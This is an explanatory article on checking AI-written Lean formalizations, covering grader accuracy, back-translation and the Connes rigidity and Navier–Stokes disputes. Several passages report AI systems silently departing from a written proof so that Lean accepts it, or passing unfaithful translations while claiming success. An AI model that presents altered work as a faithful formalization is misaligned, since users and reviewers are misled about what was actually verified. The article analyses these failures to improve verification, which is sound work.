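Rewording the question can also change a reading that the systems share. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) gave paraphrased problems to two older models. Paraphrasing ProofNet problems raised the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts that compiled in Lean from 37.5 percent to between 45 and 47 percent, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's share from 9.7 percent to about 7. The models had written the paraphrases from the formal statements, so the new wording may have been closer to Lean than the original, which could explain some of Claude's improvement. Moore and Shah measured only whether the output compiled and how much its text overlapped with a reference, so their results show that wording affects the translation but don't show how often it changes the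 meaning.

To test whether a question is ambiguous, each AI system could formalize several paraphrases of it and use a prover to check whether its own versions are equivalent. If the prover showed that the versions of "the numbers that divide n" and "the factors of n" were not equivalent, the user would know that the question was ambiguous before the dispute went any further.

### Translating back into English

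In back-translation, a model that has not seen the original question translates the formal statement into English, and a second model or a person compares the two texts. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) first remove the comments from the Lean code so that the translator has to work from the code itself. Back-translating Model A's version would produce a claim about "proper divisors", a phrase the user never wrote.

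Yu and colleagues tested a form of this method in which a program scores how similar the two texts are, using problems from China's university entrance exam. Of the statements the program accepted, 93 percent were correct, but it accepted only half of the correct statements.

Back-translation can also miss errors that are as easy to overlook in English as in Lean. Mei and Douglas describe a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. Its English version looked faithful, but two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other, so the theorem was vacuous.

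In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) also formalize the back-translation and test whether the result is equivalent to the original formalization. When they tried this on Texas statutes, rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. Mathematics has different kinds of ambiguity, so those figures may not carry over.

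### AI graders

A grader compares the question and the formal statement directly. LeanScorer, which Yu and colleagues introduced, has one model split the question into its premises and conclusions. Another model then rates the translation of each part as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. A single major inconsistency reduces the score to zero, and several minor ones lower it progressively. On the entrance exam problems, 94 percent of the statements that LeanScorer accepted were correct, and it accepted 89 percent of the correct ones. A plain AI grader accepted every correct statement, but 27 percent of what it accepted was wrong. However, LeanScorer sometimes passed the statements that ended in `True`, because all the right conditions appeared somewhere in them.

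Zhang and colleagues use a simpler rule, accepting a translation if it compiles and two models both give it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 university-level statements, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times, compared with 45 for LeanScorer, although LeanScorer ran on an older model. Mei and Douglas compared several methods on larger sets. Their own method combines an AI grader, back-translation, numerical tests and a check for empty theorems, and accepts a statement only if none of these reveals a problem. FormalAlign is a model trained to score how well a statement matches its source.

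| Method | ProofNet: wrong, among accepted | ProofNet: correct but flagged | Graduate problems: wrong, among accepted | Graduate problems: correct but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 9.2% | 14.7% | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.5 | 12.6% | 27.6% | 4.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 14.8% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 21.4% | 0.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| FormalAlign | 80.0% | 97.5% | 35.3% | 63.3% |

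The combined checks let the fewest errors through but also flag many correct statements. That tradeoff is reasonable in an important dispute, where a false alarm means some extra reading and a missed error can lead to the wrong side being declared correct. Both single graders did worse when they received statements in batches of 16, so it is better to grade statements one at a time.

Graders find long statements with several parts much harder to judge. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two mathematicians judge AI-written formalizations of postgraduate and research-level problems, all of which had already compiled. Only about 18 percent were faithful. A jury of three AI models agreed with the mathematicians on 78.5 percent of the statements, and BEq+ on 80.6 percent. Rejecting every statement would have scored higher, at about 82 percent. The jury recognized only 9 percent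 of the faithful statements.

Objections from a grader also become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the grader accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Zhang and colleagues consider a checker that misses 10 percent of wrong translations and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. If 30 percent of translations are wrong, 79 percent of its rejections are real errors, but if only 1 percent are wrong, 8 percent are. They also found few real errors among the rejections when GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54, and a later review by newer models classified only 4 of those as translation errors. That review isn't fully independent, because Opus 5.5 did the first stage.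 However, Lean also proved that nine pairs of statements GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent.

This suggests asking a grader in a dispute to support any objection with an example that Lean can check, such as a number that satisfies one version of the statement but not the other.

### Testing a statement by what follows from it

A prover can find errors that graders overlook. Zhang and colleagues discuss the claim that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In ordinary mathematics, the claim assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix, so in Lean the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis and refutes the claim. Gemini gave the Lean translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while three human reviewers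 gave it 10, 5 and 2. A prover trying to prove the negation would have a good chance of finding the zero matrix quickly.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's library of that name, reports that automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the library's statements, and that manual inspection shows the results mainly expose mistranslations. For a famous open problem, a quick proof is more likely to come from an error in the statement than from a breakthrough. In a dispute, a quick proof is harder to interpret, because a proof of one side is also what everyone is looking for. Before the contest begins, a neutral party could search briefly for both a proof and a disproof, and treat a two-line proof of something both models found difficult as a reason to reread the statement.

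A statement may still be wrong even if the short search finds nothing. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, ran automated probes on its Lean statements, testing some with both the right and the wrong answer filled in. No probe proved or refuted anything. After up to two rounds of repair, reviewers still recorded minor problems in 61 of the 200 statements, though they considered none of these problems essential to fix.

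One can test for contradictory hypotheses by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary new statement and checking whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, usually because the hypotheses imply `False`. Mei and Douglas now use this test to look for errors like the one about the Fresnel zeros. It requires a finished proof, but a prover can also try to derive `False` from the hypotheses beforehand. Passing either test doesn't rule out a contradiction, because one may be too hard for the prover to find. Mei and Douglas also check formulas by computing both sides at sample points, which catches wrong signs but can miss a formula that fails only at a few isolated values.

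New definitions need their own tests, and the easiest are small facts that everyone already accepts. For "divisor", one could prove in Lean that 6 is in `Nat.divisors 6` and is not in `Nat.properDivisors 6`. Test statements and basic lemmas about definitions make up 36.4 percent of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. These tests catch edge cases well, but only the ones somebody thought to test.

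Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, describe an error that got past such checks. They used AI agents to formalize a logic textbook, and the agents searched for counterproofs of each declaration before building on it. One long definition contained a rule for passing from a claim about y to the same claim about everything. The rule is valid only if nothing has been assumed about y, but the textbook put this condition at the very end of the definition and the agent left it out. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that used the rule and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert found the missing condition.

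A more systematic approach is to choose consequences that are together equivalent to the theorem. Han and colleagues call these shadows. If the intended theorem is that A implies both B and C, its shadows are "A implies B" and "A implies C". A candidate formalization passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. This test agreed with the mathematicians on 98.8 percent of the statements in the study and accepted no unfaithful ones. But Han and colleagues built each set of shadows from a reference formalization that people had already checked. Two sides in a dispute usually have no such reference, though they could agree on a few consequences in advance.

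Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, generate test facts from the English text, so they need no reference. They report catching 89.6 percent of bad translations with 3 percent false alarms, while an AI grader caught 63.3 percent. The workshop paper used its own benchmark of labelled errors, and natural errors may be harder to catch. The method also cannot detect a change of convention that leaves every test result the same.

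### Agreeing on the statement first

All of these methods are more useful before anyone has a proof. Once a proof exists, both sides know which wording wins, and every objection to the statement looks like an excuse. A reasonable order is:

1. Each side formalizes the question without seeing the other's version.
2. A neutral prover looks for contradictory hypotheses and tries to prove that the versions are equivalent or that they differ.
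3. If they differ, the person who asked the question chooses the meaning.
4. Someone from neither side reads the chosen statement and every definition that Mathlib does not supply.
5. The sides fix the challenge file, which Comparator will later match against any proof, and only then start searching.

If a vetted library already contains the statement, most of this work is done. *Formal Conjectures* requires a human review of every contribution, and its statements have already been used for proofs written later. Formal proofs of its statements confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and a solution of the Hopf problem, about whether the six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure. OpenAI also used the library's statement for its Navier–Stokes result, changing only technical details such as imports and notation.

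Vetting doesn't remove every error. An audit of 100 statements in one fixed set from the library found 14 that were unfaithful to the original. Seven of these changed the meaning only slightly. Of the other seven, four were unprovable as stated and three weakened the original claim, and any of them could have led to a wrong verdict or none at all.

### What a person still has to read

Someone has to read the final statement because the tests can all pass when both sides have made the same mistake. According to *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, the most reliable method available in 2024 was review by people who know the proof assistant and its library. But one reader may not be enough, since pairs of reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed on between 76 and 91 percent of the statements.

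Checking a translation by hand may take minutes for a single question, but it can take months for a whole theory. Feng and colleagues' human experts spent about six person-months on a logic textbook and directly rewrote roughly 30 percent of its major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Many of the problems came from assumptions that the book stated once, far from where it used them. When a dispute is about a paper's theorem, the reader should therefore check the paper for such assumptions as well as read the Lean code.

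A person may also have to decide what the question should have been. Erdős problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to state it in Lean showed that it needed more conditions. For example, if some prime's (k − 2)th power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. The revised problem excludes that case and requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. A prover can show that the original wording has a trivial answer, but somebody had to choose the new conditions.

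## A dispute with Lean code on both sides: the Connes rigidity conjecture

In August 2026 OpenAI published a Lean proof that a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes is false. J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied that the disproof was invalid and published Lean code in support. Both sides' code compiled. Unless Lean itself had a bug, the two sides had proved statements that don't conflict, and the task was to find where the statements differed.

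### The conjecture

Connes asked whether one can recover a group G from an algebra built out of it, called the group von Neumann algebra and written L(G). This algebra has a symbol for each element of G and contains sums of these symbols with complex coefficients. The symbols multiply the way the elements of G do. For an infinite group, the algebra also contains certain limits of these sums.

Two different groups can have the same algebra. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a group under addition modulo 4. Pairs of bits also form a group of four elements, if one adds each bit separately without carrying. These groups are not isomorphic (no relabelling turns one into the other), because adding any pair of bits to itself gives zero, but 1 + 1 is not zero modulo 4. Yet the algebra of each group is four copies of the complex numbers.

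In 1982 Connes conjectured that this cannot happen when a countable group G meets two conditions:

- **Infinite conjugacy classes (ICC).** Every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group.
- **Property (T).** Whenever the group acts on a space by length-preserving linear maps and moves some unit vectors by as little as one likes, it leaves some nonzero vector exactly where it is.

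According to the conjecture, if G meets both conditions and L(G) is isomorphic to L(H), then G is isomorphic to H. Without the ICC condition, finite groups such as the two above would be counterexamples, because they have property (T). The conjecture would also be false without property (T), because Connes proved in 1976 that the amenable ICC groups, a large class, all have the same algebra. A counterexample must therefore meet both conditions, and Nielsen denied that OpenAI's did.

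The disproof was not a great surprise. Zhou (2026), in *ICC Property (T) Groups Without W\*-Superrigidity*, recounts that mathematicians discovered many more groups with property (T) after 1982 and came to think the conjecture was too broad. Cyril Houdayer has formulated a narrower version, about certain groups of geometric origin, that these counterexamples do not affect.

### How OpenAI's and Zhou's groups work

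OpenAI announced its disproof on 1 August as one of ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the manuscripts totaled 249 pages and that the Lean repository listed no uses of `sorry`. The Connes result takes up about 37,000 lines of Lean code.

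Shuoxing Zhou had drafted a different counterexample by 27 July, five days before the announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a multi-agent system called Danus found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance. Zhou used Lean to check selected parts of the argument and takes responsibility for the rest.

Both constructions combine an abelian group D, in which the order of addition doesn't matter, with a second group H that acts on D by rearranging its elements. The combined group is written D ⋊ H. A Fourier transform gives

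L(D ⋊ H) ≅ L^∞(D̂) ⋊ H.

Here D̂ is the dual of D. Each point of D̂ assigns a complex number of size 1 to every element of D, consistently with addition. The right-hand side depends on how H moves these points and on the sizes of sets of points, but not on how the points add. So two groups have the same algebra whenever a size-preserving map between the two dual spaces matches one movement to the other, even if the map does not preserve addition.

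OpenAI keeps H fixed and changes D. In the basic pair of groups, one D behaves like pairs of bits added without carrying, so every element added to itself gives zero. In the other D, bits carry, which gives elements of order four, like 1 in arithmetic modulo 4. Zhou calls this the binary-carry construction. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so every element of order four in the combined group comes from D. One combined group has such elements and the other has none, so they are not isomorphic.

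OpenAI extended this pair to an infinite family. Weisstein explains in the encyclopedia entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that the family also answers Sorin Popa's 2013 question of whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share an algebra.

Zhou keeps both D and H and changes only the way H acts on D. The map between the two duals has the form

F(z, y) = (z, y + R(z)),

where R is built from the expression a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ in arithmetic modulo 2. Applying F twice returns every point to its starting place, so F loses no information. But F doesn't respect addition, because R contains products. The product a₁b₁ is 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), yet it is 1 at their sum, (1, 1). The two actions therefore look the same on the points of the dual and remain different on D itself. Under one of them D breaks up into simple, independent pieces for a finite part of H, and under the other it does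 not. Zhou uses this difference to prove that the groups are not isomorphic.

### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen replied to OpenAI the next day. The fullest account of the reply is *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, a report by 梦晨 (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Nielsen argued that one of OpenAI's two groups, the one built without the twist, neither is ICC nor has property (T).

OpenAI had merged its code into a single file, which no longer contained the names used in an earlier version that was split into several modules. Nielsen therefore made a table showing where each mathematical object appears. The table lists the untwisted group at line 13,700, the twisted group at line 14,069, the isomorphism of the two algebras at line 36,712 and the main theorem at line 36,954. Nielsen also followed the proof of the ICC condition from line 31,430 to line 31,610.

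The complaint about those 180 lines is that they concern objects obtained by passing to the dual, while the original group has central elements. A central element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself, and a single one besides the identity would violate ICC. Nielsen wrote that whether the lemmas cover every element of the group in the final theorem depends on how two parts of the code connect. Nielsen had not independently checked the ICC condition for the twisted group, and accepted that OpenAI's lemmas might prove it. The counterexample would still fail if even one group did not satisfy the condition.

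梦晨 lists three ways Lean could have accepted the code even though Nielsen was right. The code's definition of property (T) might differ from the standard one. The proof might cover only part of the group but count as a proof for all of it. Or the group in the code might not be the one that OpenAI describes in the accompanying text.

These possibilities are not equally damaging. If the main theorem states that a group is ICC, the kernel won't accept lemmas about some other object without a proof that connects the two. Only a kernel bug could let a gap in that connection through. Such a bug is possible, since de Moura and his colleagues had fixed one only days earlier, but nothing in Nielsen's objection points to one. A mismatch between the code and the text would embarrass OpenAI, but the conjecture would still be false, because any two groups with the required properties refute it.

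The remaining possibility is that the definitions are wrong. If the code defined property (T) or ICC too loosely, OpenAI could have proved a true theorem that has no bearing on the conjecture. Nielsen takes a similar position, granting that OpenAI's code may prove everything it states but disputing whether those statements match the conjecture. To settle that, someone would have to read the main theorem and the definitions it uses.

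### Comparing the two files

The most direct test is to put both files into one Lean project and try to derive a contradiction. Both must first compile under the same version of Lean. Nielsen's code compiled under version 4.32.2, and code written for one version often fails under another. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of formal proofs that AI agents keep up to date. When the archive moved from a test release of Lean 4.32 to one of Lean 4.33, 100 of its 143 projects stopped compiling and needed repairs. The archive now contains a project called "Infinite Connes rigidity", probably adapted from OpenAI's code. It compiles in about 94 seconds, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle.

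Suppose OpenAI's file contains a proof `hA` that a group `GA` is ICC, and Nielsen's contains a proof `hB` that a group `GB` is not. The first step is to check whether `hB hA` proves `False`, as in the dispute over n² + n + 41. Lean will probably report a type mismatch, because the two files use different groups, different definitions of ICC, or both.

To separate these cases, one can state both results with the same definition:

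```lean
import Mathlib

def ICC (G : Type) [Group G] : Prop :=
  ∀ g : G, g ≠ 1 → (Set.range fun h : G => h * g * h⁻¹).Infinite

theorem mustDiffer (GA GB : Type) [Group GA] [Group GB]
    (hA : ICC GA) (hB : ¬ ICC GB) : IsEmpty (GA ≃* GB) := sorry
```

The symbol `≃*` stands for an isomorphism between groups, and `IsEmpty` means that none exists. The `sorry` is easy to replace with a proof. An isomorphism would map the infinitely many conjugates of each nonidentity element of `GA` to infinitely many conjugates in `GB`, so `GB` would be ICC, which it is not.

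So the following four claims cannot all be true:

1. OpenAI's group is ICC by OpenAI's definition.
2. Nielsen's group is not ICC by Nielsen's definition.
3. The two definitions are equivalent.
4. The two groups are isomorphic.

If the two files prove the first two claims, the third or the fourth must be false, and a prover can try to disprove each. If the definitions agree and the groups differ, Nielsen has proved something about a group that OpenAI's theorem doesn't use. If the definitions differ, someone has to compare each one with a textbook definition. The same procedure works for property (T).

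Some differences are harmless. For example, Weisstein requires an ICC group to be infinite, while the definition above also admits the one-element group. This cannot affect the conjecture, because no other group has the same algebra as that group.

An objector can make a stronger case by importing the other side's definitions. Nielsen could try to prove that the integers modulo 4 satisfy OpenAI's definition of ICC, or that the integers satisfy its definition of property (T). Both claims are false in ordinary mathematics, so a few lines proving either one would show that the definition is faulty, and nobody would need to trace the rest of the file. Nielsen's abstract, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), instead describes formalizing both obstructions "independently in Lean 4". If this means that Nielsen restated the groups from scratch, compiling the code doesn't show that it concerns OpenAI's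 groups.

### Whether anyone has ruled on the objection

No specialist in von Neumann algebras appears to have published a judgment of Nielsen's objection. Zhou comes closest by describing OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). Zhou thanks Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom, an authority on property (T), for comments on the paper, but they may not have examined OpenAI's groups. Weisstein also treats the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI. On the other side, 梦晨 ended the August report by calling the conjecture open, and theHigherGeometer was still sharing Nielsen's abstract on 13 September, without judging it.

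Nielsen's later record is a reason for some caution about the Connes objection. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026) reports that Jennifer Nielsen, a physics doctoral student at Kansas and apparently the same person, rejected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November and kept rejecting it after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it. This is weak evidence, because the Connes objection concerns different code.

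Whether the conjecture holds no longer depends on OpenAI's groups. Zhou proves that H sends every nonzero element of D to infinitely many different elements. This rules out nonzero central elements in D, the kind of problem Nielsen alleged in OpenAI's group. Zhou proves property (T) separately.

An unsigned and undated document on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives a third counterexample, which is easier to check by hand. Its first group consists of pairs (v, g), where v is a list of four integers and g belongs to Sp₄(ℤ), a group of 4 × 4 integer matrices that preserve a certain form. The rule for combining them is

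(v, g)(w, h) = (v + gw, gh).

The proof that this group is ICC has three cases. Write I for the identity matrix.

- If g is neither I nor −I, then g already has infinitely many conjugates among the matrices.
- If g is I and v is not zero, conjugating by matrices h gives the elements (hv, I), and there are infinitely many of them.
- If g is −I, conjugating by (m, I) gives (v + 2m, −I), which is different for every m.

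It is a textbook result that the first group has property (T). The second group shifts v by half of an integer vector W(g) that depends on the matrix g. The two groups share a subgroup that has finite index in both, so the second group also has property (T). In the first group, the pairs (0, g) form a copy of Sp₄(ℤ) that maps one-to-one onto the matrices. The second group contains no such copy, so the two groups are not isomorphic. Their algebras are isomorphic because the half-vectors correspond to functions that both algebras contain.

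The written proof is about ten pages long, while OpenAI's Lean code is 37,000 lines. If either this counterexample or Zhou's is correct, the conjecture is false and Nielsen's objection can affect only the credit due to OpenAI. A second, simpler counterexample was more useful than a closer study of the first for finding out which side was right about the conjecture.

Nielsen, who already opposed the result, was left to compare OpenAI's code with the conjecture. At ten seconds a line, reading the whole file would take more than 100 hours, so a reply within a day must have relied on selected passages or on help from software. Neither OpenAI, Nielsen nor any neutral party seems to have published a build that combines the two files. Someone who knows Lean could probably try the first steps in a day or two, but deciding whether the definition of property (T) is the standard one would also require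 someone who knows the subject.

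## Whether a verified theorem vindicates the argument an AI gave

In the Connes dispute, later counterexamples addressed whether the conjecture is true, but did not settle whether OpenAI's argument was sound. Likewise, a formal proof can establish which of two answers is right but may leave open whose reasoning was right, because a flawed argument can reach a correct answer.

### A faulty proof of a true theorem

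Suppose models A and B agree that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but B rejects A's proof. The proof is the faulty one that ChatGPT repaired for Bastounis and colleagues. It uses the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asserts that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. Together, the two mistakes lead to a true conclusion.

A Lean proof with the right factorization takes a few lines:

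```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

This doesn't test B's objection. To do that, someone has to state A's step as a separate claim:

```lean
theorem stepIsFalse :
    ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by
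  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

The two sides differ at x = 0, so the step is false and B was right.

ChatGPT's silent repair is unsurprising given how AI systems usually produce Lean code. The system drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this procedure stops as soon as the code proves the theorem, whether or not the code still follows the written proof. If a step in the written proof is false, the system can succeed only by departing from that step.

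### Checking an argument step by step

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep the written argument intact. A language model first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. It then states each step as its own lemma in Lean, and a prover tries to derive the lemma from the steps it is supposed to depend on. If the prover fails, it tries to prove the lemma's negation, and success suggests that the written step is wrong. This would probably have caught the factorization in A's proof.

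Without the graph, provers take shortcuts. In one example, a single arithmetic tactic replaced three written steps. In another, the text derived its third lemma from the second, but the Lean code derived it from the first, so a bad inference from the second lemma to the third would have gone unnoticed.

Cabral and colleagues score a translation by marking each step from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, changing the mark to zero if the code fails to compile or the step uses the wrong premises, and averaging the marks. On 184 undergraduate problems, their system scored 0.545, against 0.123 for translating the whole proof at once. The gap somewhat overstates the advantage, because a system that enforces the graph automatically passes the premise check. Today's models would presumably do better than those of 2025.

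Lean can show that a step in an AI's argument is false, but even if every step passes, a reader still has to judge whether the reasons given for them are good. Suppose an AI argues that 7 is prime because 5 is prime. Both claims are true, and Lean will accept a proof that the first follows from the second, because a prover can ignore 5 and check 7 directly.

Translating whole books in this way has gone badly. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, producing 45,000 declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the result. Meta reported that 56 percent of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalized statement there without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

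### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on a blog, AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean.

The code description in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository lists two Navier–Stokes theorems. In both, for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. One theorem covers periodic flows, and the other covers flows in all of space but rules out only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* discusses whether OpenAI chose the right version of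 the problem, which is a question about the statement.

Bastounis and colleagues looked inside the proof and compared two of the paper's estimates with the closest Lean theorems. One concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and F is a known smooth function with average zero. The estimate bounds the solution φ, written N⁻¹F, and its derivatives up to order m:

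Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁴

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁵

The Cᵐ norm is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The paper's bound therefore uses four more derivatives of F than it controls in φ, and the Lean bound uses five, so the Lean result is weaker.

The number four comes from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. A bound on m + 4 derivatives makes wave k no larger than a constant times |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Undoing N can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ, which leaves |k|⁻³. The number of pairs at distance about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. With only three extra derivatives, the total would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite.

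This calculation proves the paper's estimate in outline, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt the estimate. The Lean code uses a general lemma that loses four derivatives, in addition to the one already lost in undoing N. F has derivatives of every order, and the finished Lean proof shows that five are enough for its own route to the theorem.

The other estimate belongs to a proof that two solutions must be the same. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The paper and the code both bound the effect of the pressure difference near the edge of a ball of radius R, but the bounds have different forms:

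Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

B measures the size of w in and around the ball, A measures the size of its gradient, and C is a constant that may differ between the two. The last terms match once the factor 1/R is multiplied through. The other terms differ because the proofs use different versions of a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. OpenAI's paper cites a known version, while the Lean code uses one that is easier to prove but needs an extra derivative, which is where A comes from.

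Bastounis and colleagues explain that the paper's own inequality between A and B isn't enough to derive the printed bound from the Lean bound. But the Lean bound is stronger in one respect because it holds at every time in the interval, while the printed bound holds at almost every time. The two bounds can probably serve the same purpose, since a standard inequality bounds B by a constant times A + 1/R, and so when A is large the leading term of either bound is a multiple of A^(3/2)/R.

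### What the critics claim, and the replies

Neither example shows a mistake in OpenAI's paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that either does. They accept the theorem and ask only that the written proof go through ordinary peer review. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, quotes Hansen as saying "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong". Hansen added that they weren't calling it correct either, and that both versions may well solve the problem.

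Verifying a theorem in Lean can give some confidence in the written argument, and the suggestion that it may give none goes a little too far. Every proof of a false theorem contains a mistake, so learning that the theorem is true removes one reason to expect a mistake in the argument. Lean has also checked any lemma whose formal version matches the text.

Two examples can't show how common mismatches are. ChatGPT found each in a little over three minutes, after a prompt that named the passage and expressed concern about its translation. Bastounis and colleagues then worked through the code themselves, a process they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They also expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but have made only a preliminary examination of it.

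OpenAI does not appear to have replied. Reed, writing on 8 October, left open whether the company would revise or defend the code. Reed also wrote that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical, but the repository's description is narrower and refers to formalizations of "the results" in the papers. Bastounis and colleagues could answer that a numbered lemma is also a result.

Press reports often blurred the distinction between verifying a theorem and verifying the argument an AI gave for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the code a formalization of the argument, and Scientific American reported that certification in Lean all but guarantees the proof's correctness. Quanta Magazine was more careful, writing that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

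No Lean developer seems to have answered the paper directly either. Buzzard posted four questions in November about whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but they don't cover whether the proofs match, so OpenAI's code could pass his test despite both discrepancies.

### Why ambiguity can be harder than the halting problem

The same paper's theorem about ambiguous prose starts from an innocent-looking passage. A textbook author takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

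The identity is trivial if n exists. When p is x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A careless Lean translation compiles anyway. Mathlib's `sInf`, which finds the least element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and proves an identity about a number that the textbook never defined.

To translate the passage faithfully, an AI system has to find out whether n exists. Polynomial equations with nine unknowns can encode any computer program, so that the equation for n has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The textbook's number then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Someone with a perfect solver for the halting problem could test the inputs one by one and would eventually find such an input if one existed. But if the program halts on every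 input, the search never ends, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works in every case. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n makes the problem harder without limit.

This is a much smaller obstacle in ordinary disputes than it sounds, because a translator can avoid it if it is allowed to answer "I can't tell". Proof search has a similar worst case, since no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is provable in Lean. AI provers still prove a great many statements.

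A translator can also state the assumption explicitly. Mathlib's `Nat.find` returns the least number with a given property only if someone supplies a proof that one exists, so the reader would see a theorem that depends on an open condition. Human referees have no general method for settling such conditions, so the theorem is no reason to prefer peer review to Lean.

Most ambiguities in disputes are also of another kind. The user who asked about "divisors", for example, could resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. The Navier–Stokes discrepancies didn't come from ambiguity, because "four derivatives" has only one meaning. The `sInf` example still supports the rule that when code takes the least element of a set, someone should ask for a proof that the set isn't empty.

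### When a right answer isn't enough

If two models disagree about whether solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down, the user can rely on the Lean theorem and ignore the paper. The theorem is not enough for someone who wants to reuse part of an argument. A mistakenly claimed that (x − 1)(x + 1)² is nonnegative for x ≥ −1, but the original theorem was still true. The same claim gives a false theorem about x³ + x² − x − 1, which does equal that product, because it implies that this polynomial is nonnegative for x ≥ −1 when its value at x = 0 is −1.

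The missing derivative could matter in the same way. Suppose another mathematician applies the estimate ten times. The printed version uses up 40 derivatives and the Lean version 50, so an argument with only 45 to spare would work only with the printed version. The mathematician can cite the printed lemma, but Lean's check doesn't cover it.

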